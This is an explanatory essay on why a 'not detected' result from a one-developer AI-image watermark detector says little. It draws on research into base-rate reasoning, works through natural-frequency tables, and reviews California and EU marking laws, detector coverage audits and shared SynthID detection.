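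Bar-Hillel argued that people rank information by how relevant it seems and ignore what looks irrelevant. In the cab problem, the city's mix of cabs seems to have little to do with the particular accident, but people use the base rate more if the problem says that one company's drivers cause most of the accidents. For a detector, this suggests that a user would give little weight to "30% of pictures online are AI-made" but might give much more to "Most of the pictures this account posted last month turned out to be AI-made."

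In *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) disputed the usual summary of this research. He read the experiments as showing that people almost always use base rates to some extent, as in the five-point gap between Kahneman and Tversky's groups. People use base rates more when they have learned them from experience, when the numbers are frequencies, and when the base rate is more informative than the details of the case. He also objected to calling people irrational for ignoring a base rate that may not apply, because real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or out of date, and the case at hand may not be a random draw from the group they describe.

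His objection fits suspicious pictures well. The picture of the minister isn't a random sample from all the pictures on the internet, so a reader who ignored an internet-wide figure could be behaving sensibly. It would be a mistake to ignore a figure for new accounts that post political scandals, if one existed. Koehler's point about experience also suggests that a fact-checker who learns how dozens of cases turned out may use base rates well without calculating one.

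### Counting pictures instead of multiplying odds

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people gave many more correct answers when probability problems were rewritten in natural frequencies. These are whole-number counts that include the base rate, such as "10 of 1,000 women have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive". *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* reproduces one of their examples. Of 1,000 women, 103 test positive, and 8 of those 103 have cancer. The other 897 test negative, and 2 of them have cancer.

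Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, explain why counts help. With percentages, people have to multiply the base rate by the sensitivity and the false alarm rate and then divide. With counts, they only have to find the right two groups and compare them. The base rate is also harder to neglect, because the group sizes already reflect it.

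The same method works for the illustrative detector, which has a sensitivity of 90% and, for simplicity, no false alarms. Suppose a newsroom checks 1,000 images, of which 500 are AI-made. The developer's tools made 30% of those, or 150, and the detector finds the signal in 135. The 865 negatives are the 500 images made without AI, the 350 from other AI, and the 15 that the detector missed. So 365 of the 865 negatives, or 42%, are AI-made.

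If 900 of the 1,000 images are AI-made, the developer's share is 270, and the detector finds 243 of them. The detector performs as well as before, but 657 of its 757 negatives (87%) are now AI-made. The table also includes a pile with few AI images.

| AI-made, per 1,000 | From the developer | Detected | Negative results | AI-made among the negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 27 | 973 | 73 (7.5%) |
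| 500 | 150 | 135 | 865 | 365 (42%) |
| 900 | 270 | 243 | 757 | 657 (87%) |

The counts also show where the remaining AI images come from, which a likelihood ratio does not. Only 15 of the 865 negatives in the middle row came from the developer's tools, and only 27 of the 757 in the bottom row.

Presenting numbers as counts, as in this table, helps people reason about base rates, but most still get the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in which 24% of people solved such problems when given counts (natural frequencies), compared with 4% when given probabilities. In Weber and colleagues' own experiment, many participants converted the counts back into probabilities, probably because school had taught them to, and so lost the benefit.

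The gain also varies between groups. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* reports that natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 38.8%. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009), a survey of 342 college students, found that the benefit went mainly to those already good with numbers. Pictures may help the others. *Improving Bayesian Reasoning*, an editorial introducing a collection of studies, reports that grids showing natural frequencies helped medical patients with poor number skills the most. A detector could draw 1,000 small squares and color the 135 it would flag and the 365 it wouldn't.

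Most of these failures may matter less for a detector than for a classroom problem. Participants had to work out the answer from the counts, whereas a tool can do the arithmetic and print "365 of 865". Its message could be short:

> Suppose 500 of every 1,000 images like yours are AI-made, and 150 of those come from our tools. We would find our watermark in about 135 images and not in the other 865. Of those 865, about 365 would still be AI-made.

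Counts may also make the missed images easier to picture. Eldridge describes how "the probability that this match has occurred by chance is 1 in 100,000" makes another match sound very unlikely, while "out of every 100,000 people, 1 will show a match" makes people think of the others who match. Thinking of those others might worry a prosecutor relying on DNA evidence, but a similar effect would probably help someone reading a negative result, who needs to remember the AI images that the tool can't recognize.

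The familiar test problems ask about positive results, such as how many women with a positive mammogram have cancer, and the answer is surprisingly low. For negative results from a detector that recognizes one developer's output, the answer is surprisingly high, at 365 of 865. A negative mammogram is reassuring, since only 2 of the 897 women who test negative in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's example have cancer. A reader used to medical tests may therefore take 365 of 865 for a misprint, and the success rates from mammogram problems can't show whether she would accept it.

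### Who could supply the base rate

Using natural frequencies requires knowing the prevalence. Eldridge points out that many forensic fields can't use them for this reason, and AI images have the same problem. The message above starts with "suppose" because its author had to choose the figure of 500. It also depends on what "images like yours" means. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain is unclear in the same way when nobody explains whether the 30% refers to the day, the area or similar past forecasts.

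The developer sees every upload and knows how many its detector flags, but it can't estimate how many uploads are AI-made without also knowing the detector's coverage. Suppose the detector flags 1% of uploads. At 30% coverage, it would flag 27% of AI-made files, so about 3.7% of uploads would be AI-made, and a typical file that tests negative would have about a 3% chance of being AI-made. At 5% coverage, it would flag only 4.5% of AI-made files, so about 22% of uploads would be AI-made, and that chance would be about 21%. If false alarms are negligible, the developer does know that at least 1% of uploads are AI-made.

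A base rate averaged over all uploads would not suit most users, because some upload pictures they have just generated to test the tool, while others upload a photograph from a political scandal. The developer usually can't tell these users apart. It could ask what kind of picture they are uploading and where it appeared, but then it would need a separate base rate for each answer.

A social network knows more about the circumstances, such as how old an account is, what it posted before, and whether a file had Content Credentials when it arrived. It could also pay investigators to trace the pictures in a random sample of posts. That would give a measured base rate for the network, perhaps with separate figures for new accounts or breaking news, although investigators would fail to trace many pictures. People tend to check pictures that look suspicious, though, so the rate among checked pictures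 is probably higher than the rate among all posts.

A newsroom's own past cases are the most relevant ones to use, if it records how they ended. In the imaginary newsroom described earlier, the base rate was 40%, and 38 of the 98 negatives (39%) were AI-made. The editor can get both figures from her records.

With only 98 cases, the true figure could easily be from about 29% to 49%. A new generator or an election could also make last year's cases a poor guide. Still, journalists could learn to use such figures. The editorial on Bayesian reasoning describes a study by Mandel in which brief training with natural-frequency trees made intelligence analysts' probability estimates more consistent.

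The reader knows things that none of the others do. She may know that the sender often forwards hoaxes, that the minister was abroad that day, or that her cousin really went to Portugal. This information can move the prior much further than a detector's negative result can. But she usually doesn't know how common AI images are among similar pictures, and the UK experiment suggests that people can't make up for this by looking at the image.

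The tool could combine the reader's knowledge of the context with the developer's knowledge of the detector's sensitivity. Before showing a result, it could ask the reader how many of 100 pictures like this one she would expect to be AI-made. It could then do the calculation for her, or show the rows for 100, 500 and 900 and let her pick the closest, so she wouldn't have to multiply odds. It could also show her that weak evidence for "no AI" slightly lowers her estimate rather than raising it.

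But many people type "50%" when they mean that they don't know, and the tool would turn their uncertainty into a precise-looking 42%. The answer would still depend on a guess about coverage, since at 5% coverage the same reader should end at 49%. There is also little evidence that people will use such an aid. In a jury experiment by Nance and Morris, which Morrison and colleagues review, some participants got a chart that converted prior probabilities into updated ones for a likelihood ratio of 25. They treated the evidence as if its ratio were between 4.1 and 5.4, which was no closer to 25 than the 4.5 to 9.0 for people who saw only the number.

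## Whether coverage can grow wide enough

Coverage mostly determines how much a negative result should lower your suspicion that AI made a file. Two sets of legal rules, one in California and one in the EU, are now pushing coverage up. Both began to apply on August 2, 2026. Each makes a company responsible only for its own output, which helps explain why there are so many one-developer detectors.

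### Why the law produces one-developer detectors

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) at first covered companies whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly users. These companies must build a hidden disclosure into the images, video and audio their systems create, and must offer a free public tool that lets people assess whether the company's own system created or altered a file. The act sets no such duties for text. Government lawyers can sue for $5,000 for each day of violation, or about $1.8 million a year, which is a small sum for the largest AI companies.

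An amendment, SB 1000, became law on September 30, 2026 and took effect immediately (text in CalMatters, 2026). The act now covers systems of any size that the public in California can use. It renames the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool", which is a better name because the software looks for one company's mark and can't recognize AI in general. A company may also send its users to another organization's tool if that tool can read the company's marks. Tools no longer have to account for AI edits that only crop, resize, sharpen or recolor a picture, so a negative result doesn't rule out such edits.

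The EU AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form and to make them detectable. In the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which fills in the details, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) ask signatories for a free tool that can verify whether "their AI system" generated or manipulated a file. California's rule is similar, and in a press release from Senator Becker's office, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs who led the drafting credit the California act with an instrumental role in shaping their rules.

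The division is also practical, because a company can usually read only its own watermark. A detector that covers every developer's output would have to find unintended traces of generation, and Bontcheva and colleagues made that kind of detection optional because they didn't consider it mature enough.

### What a tool must report when it finds nothing

California's act has no rule on negative results, but it requires the tool to output any "system provenance data" it detects, meaning information about the device, system or service that made a file, or about the file's authenticity, that can't reasonably be traced to a user. This requirement isn't limited to the company's own data. If a tool reads a file's Content Credentials and finds another AI company's name, it apparently has to show the name, so some users who get a negative result would still see direct evidence of AI. However, the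 act doesn't require the tool to look for other companies' data.

Google's flat denial and OpenAI's "not detected" both seem to satisfy the act. Showing no result might not satisfy it, because the user couldn't assess whether the company's system made the file. The act also doesn't let a company restrict the tool to trained users, as some critics of partial detectors would like, unless it needs reasonable limits for security or to prevent misuse.

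The legislature knew about the implied authenticity effect when it amended the act. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the bill's author warns that visible labels imply "that unlabeled content is authentic". The amendment removed the duty to offer visible labels, but it did not address people who draw the same inference when a detector finds no mark.

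Many more people may soon see something like a negative result. From January 1, 2027, the amended wording in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) requires social networks, search engines and other large platforms to tell California users whether a file has provenance data. Platforms will presumably have to tell users when a file has none, but the law doesn't prescribe the words. The duty covers only data that follows widely adopted standards, so a platform could report "no provenance data" for a picture with a proprietary watermark that it can't read.

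The EU code covers results in more detail, though it has no rule on negatives either. A signatory must present results clearly and state whether each is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. Its tools count as effective only if people can understand what the results mean, though testing this with users is optional. The requirement that people understand results would be a regulator's best starting point for challenging a bare "not detected", especially given how people interpreted the NHS's equally bare wording for Covid-19 tests.

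One provision, which requires that users be able to download a digitally signed copy of a result, could make matters worse. The copy must contain the time, the identity of the detector and a hash, a short code computed from the file. Bontcheva and colleagues don't restrict this to positive results, so someone who made a fake with an unmarked model could circulate it with a genuine signed certificate that OpenAI's detector found nothing. The certificate would be harder to forge than a screenshot, and people would more easily mistake it for proof that the file wasn't made with AI. A good scope statement inside the signed file would help, since it would stay with the result.

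Signatories must also measure their error rates, including on screenshots, crops and pictures that someone has printed and scanned. Readers need this sensitivity information to interpret a negative result, but the code doesn't require anyone to publish it.

### What companies have done so far

The EU gave systems on the market before August 2, 2026 until December 2 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Ball (2026) estimates in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most of the chatbots and image generators people used last summer are in this group. The December date therefore matters more for coverage than the August one. Companies that miss the December deadline risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

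The deadline doesn't put marks on existing files. If half of the AI images in circulation were made before their generators began marking output, coverage can't exceed 0.5, even if every generator now complies. This limit matters less for a picture of yesterday's rally than for one that supposedly shows a politician in 2024.

A European Commission list (2026) showed that 103 organizations had signed the code's section on marking and detection as of November 18, up from 82 when Indicator counted in August. The total is a weak measure of coverage, since Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council count as much as Google. Non-signatories still have to obey the AI Act, but they haven't made the code's promises about detectors.

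The audit by Indicator and WITNESS gives a better idea of how the large generators compare. Seven of the 13 companies appeared to have no public detector, and only one detector caught all of its own company's images. The auditors chose companies whose traffic exceeded California's original threshold and ran 243 tests. The audit covered general chatbots such as Grok, image generators such as Midjourney, makers of AI avatars, and the audio companies ElevenLabs and Suno. It left out Anthropic, which doesn't generate photorealistic images.

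A company without a detector may still mark its output, but a mark that no available tool can read adds nothing to coverage. This gap may have narrowed since August, because SB 1000 lets companies point to someone else's tool. The amendment may also have made the gap easier to excuse, because it bars earlier lawsuits from going ahead over conduct that the new version allows.

Six of the 13 companies have signed the EU code's section on marking: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Adobe, ElevenLabs, HeyGen, Midjourney, Suno, TikTok and xAI, the maker of Grok, are not on the November list. Some of these seven mark their output anyway, so the list doesn't show how many generators mark theirs.

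In a separate audit, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled 169 of them (33%). This rate measures coverage less directly, because a post can lack a label even when the file contains a mark. Google and Meta, for example, regularly failed to label content from their own tools, which probably had marks.

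By its own count, Google has put SynthID watermarks in more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, up from about 100 billion in May, reports Constantin (2026) in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*. Coverage can't be calculated from that figure without a similar count for everyone else's output. A useful study would collect, from the places where people encounter them, AI images whose origin investigators had established, and count how many had a readable mark. The result would still apply only to files like those in the sample.

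### Sharing one detector

Companies can raise coverage without a new law by letting one tool read several companies' marks. The main example is Google's public SynthID Detector, which reads watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Anyone with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account can use it.

Suppose a newsroom receives AI-made images that have lost their metadata, and that Google's tools made 20% of them and OpenAI's made another 25%. Suppose also that each detector has 90% sensitivity to images from the developers it covers. A negative result in the Gemini app, which recognizes only Google's watermarks, then has a likelihood ratio of 0.82 and lowers a 50% suspicion that an image is AI-made to 45%. A negative result from the SynthID Detector, which covers both developers, is more useful. Its likelihood ratio is about 0.6, which lowers the same suspicion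 to 37%.

The shared site looks only for SynthID watermarks, while Gemini can also read other companies' Content Credentials. An original file with credentials from a company outside the partnership could therefore come back negative on the site even though Gemini can show its origin. Similarly, OpenAI's page can recognize an untouched ChatGPT picture from 2025 by its credentials, but the site can't because the picture has no SynthID watermark. If you have the original file, it makes sense to check for both watermarks and credentials before treating a negative result as informative.

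The list of partners can also mislead users. In July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) named ElevenLabs among the companies working with Google on SynthID. In October, ElevenLabs wasn't among the companies whose marks the detector could read. A user who remembered the July announcement might wrongly take a negative result as evidence that a voice recording didn't come from ElevenLabs.

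The EU code should make sharing more common. Fact-checkers now have to upload an image to each company's detector in turn, as the picture-industry association CEPIC points out. By February 2, 2027, signatories must adopt at least one of these ways around that:

- a common interface that sends a file to the right detectors and collects their answers
- a publicly readable "signpost" in each file that names the detector to use
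- a joint detector run by a group of signatories, which other signatories can join
- another method that works about as well

A common interface and a signpost would affect negative results quite differently. If a common interface queried every signatory's detector, a negative would be evidence against a mark from any of them. A signpost mainly helps people find the right detector when a file is marked. If someone destroys the signpost but not the watermark, a user may see no signpost and stop there, although the right detector would have recognized the file. A tool that relied on signposts alone could miss marked files in the same way.

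Querying many detectors also increases false alarms. If 100 independent detectors each flag 0.1% of unmarked files, together they will flag almost 10% of them. To bring the combined rate back to 0.1%, each detector would have to cut its own rate about a hundredfold, and the stricter threshold would make it miss more watermarks. With ten detectors the combined rate is only about 1%, so it would be sensible to start with detectors for the largest generators. Content Credentials largely avoid the problem because any tool can read their public format and check the signature.

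### What wider coverage would buy

The table shows the likelihood ratio for the AI question, recalculated at three levels of coverage with the same 0.1% false-positive rate. Each cell also shows what a 50% suspicion of AI becomes after a negative result. The sensitivity of 0.5 represents badly degraded files, and 0.98 represents Google's harshest laboratory test.

| Coverage | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 0.9 | Sensitivity 0.98 |
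|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.85 (46%) | 0.73 (42%) | 0.71 (41%) |
| 0.6 | 0.70 (41%) | 0.46 (32%) | 0.41 (29%) |
| 0.9 | 0.55 (36%) | 0.19 (16%) | 0.12 (11%) |

At coverage of 0.3, a better decoder still hardly matters, but at 0.9 it lowers the answer from 36% to 11%. So if marking becomes nearly universal, the durability of the marks will matter much more than it does now. California's rule should help, because from January 2027 platforms may not knowingly strip standard provenance data from uploaded files.

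### The limit that open models and deceivers set

Coverage could conceivably reach 0.9 for the AI images that ordinary people make with popular apps. That is much harder to imagine for fakes, because anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its trained parameters) and run it without a watermark. The watermark is especially easy to leave out when separate software adds it to the finished image.

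California dropped the user threshold from its act partly to cover people who download and modify open-source systems, according to the Senate committee's analysis. But the act covers only systems that the public can access, so a person who alters a model for private use seems to fall outside it. Developers must act when they learn that an identifiable licensee has removed the marking, though they don't have to monitor anyone. From January 2027, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer ones that don't mark their output. That could make unmarked models harder to find, but people could keep the copies they already have.

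The EU code is more lenient. A signatory must normally prohibit users from removing metadata marks, but for a free and open-source model it only has to mention in the documentation that keeping them is good practice.

Deceivers don't need technical skill to avoid marks, either, because other people build services for them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) describes how open-source models have contributed to the growth of websites that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. People visited such sites more than 200 million times in the first half of 2024. The EU banned these systems on December 2, 2026, but operators who ignore the ban are unlikely to obey the marking rules. So a teenager who checks a fake picture of herself may well get a negative result, even if every reputable company marks all its output.

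The effect on coverage is easy to calculate. If generators in general reach 0.9, and a share q of deceivers deliberately choose an unmarked one while the rest use the same tools as everyone else, coverage among fakes is

0.9 × (1 − q)

If 30% of deceivers avoid the generators that detectors cover, and 90% of the rest use them, coverage among fakes is 0.63. A negative result at 90% sensitivity then lowers a 50% suspicion to 30%. If 80% avoid them, coverage is 0.18 and the suspicion falls only to 46%. Nobody has measured the share who avoid them, and it must vary a lot. A student who fakes a doctor's note in a hurry will probably use whatever app is on his phone, while a professional propagandist has good reason to run his own model.

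This is a reason to keep widening coverage even though doing so won't stop determined forgers. Each gain makes the careless fakes detectable and makes the others take more effort.

Marks on real photographs will also change what a negative result means. California will require cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028 to record by default which device took a photo. A tool that looked for both AI marks and camera marks could then find neither. Suppose it would flag 27% of AI images, as a detector with 30% coverage and 90% sensitivity does, and would find surviving camera marks in 30% of real photographs. It would find neither mark in 73% of the AI images and 70% of the real ones, so this result would barely help tell them apart. If it found camera marks in half of real photographs, finding neither mark would raise a 50% suspicion of AI to 59%. Readers who had learned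 to be reassured by "nothing found" would then have to treat it as slight evidence of AI.
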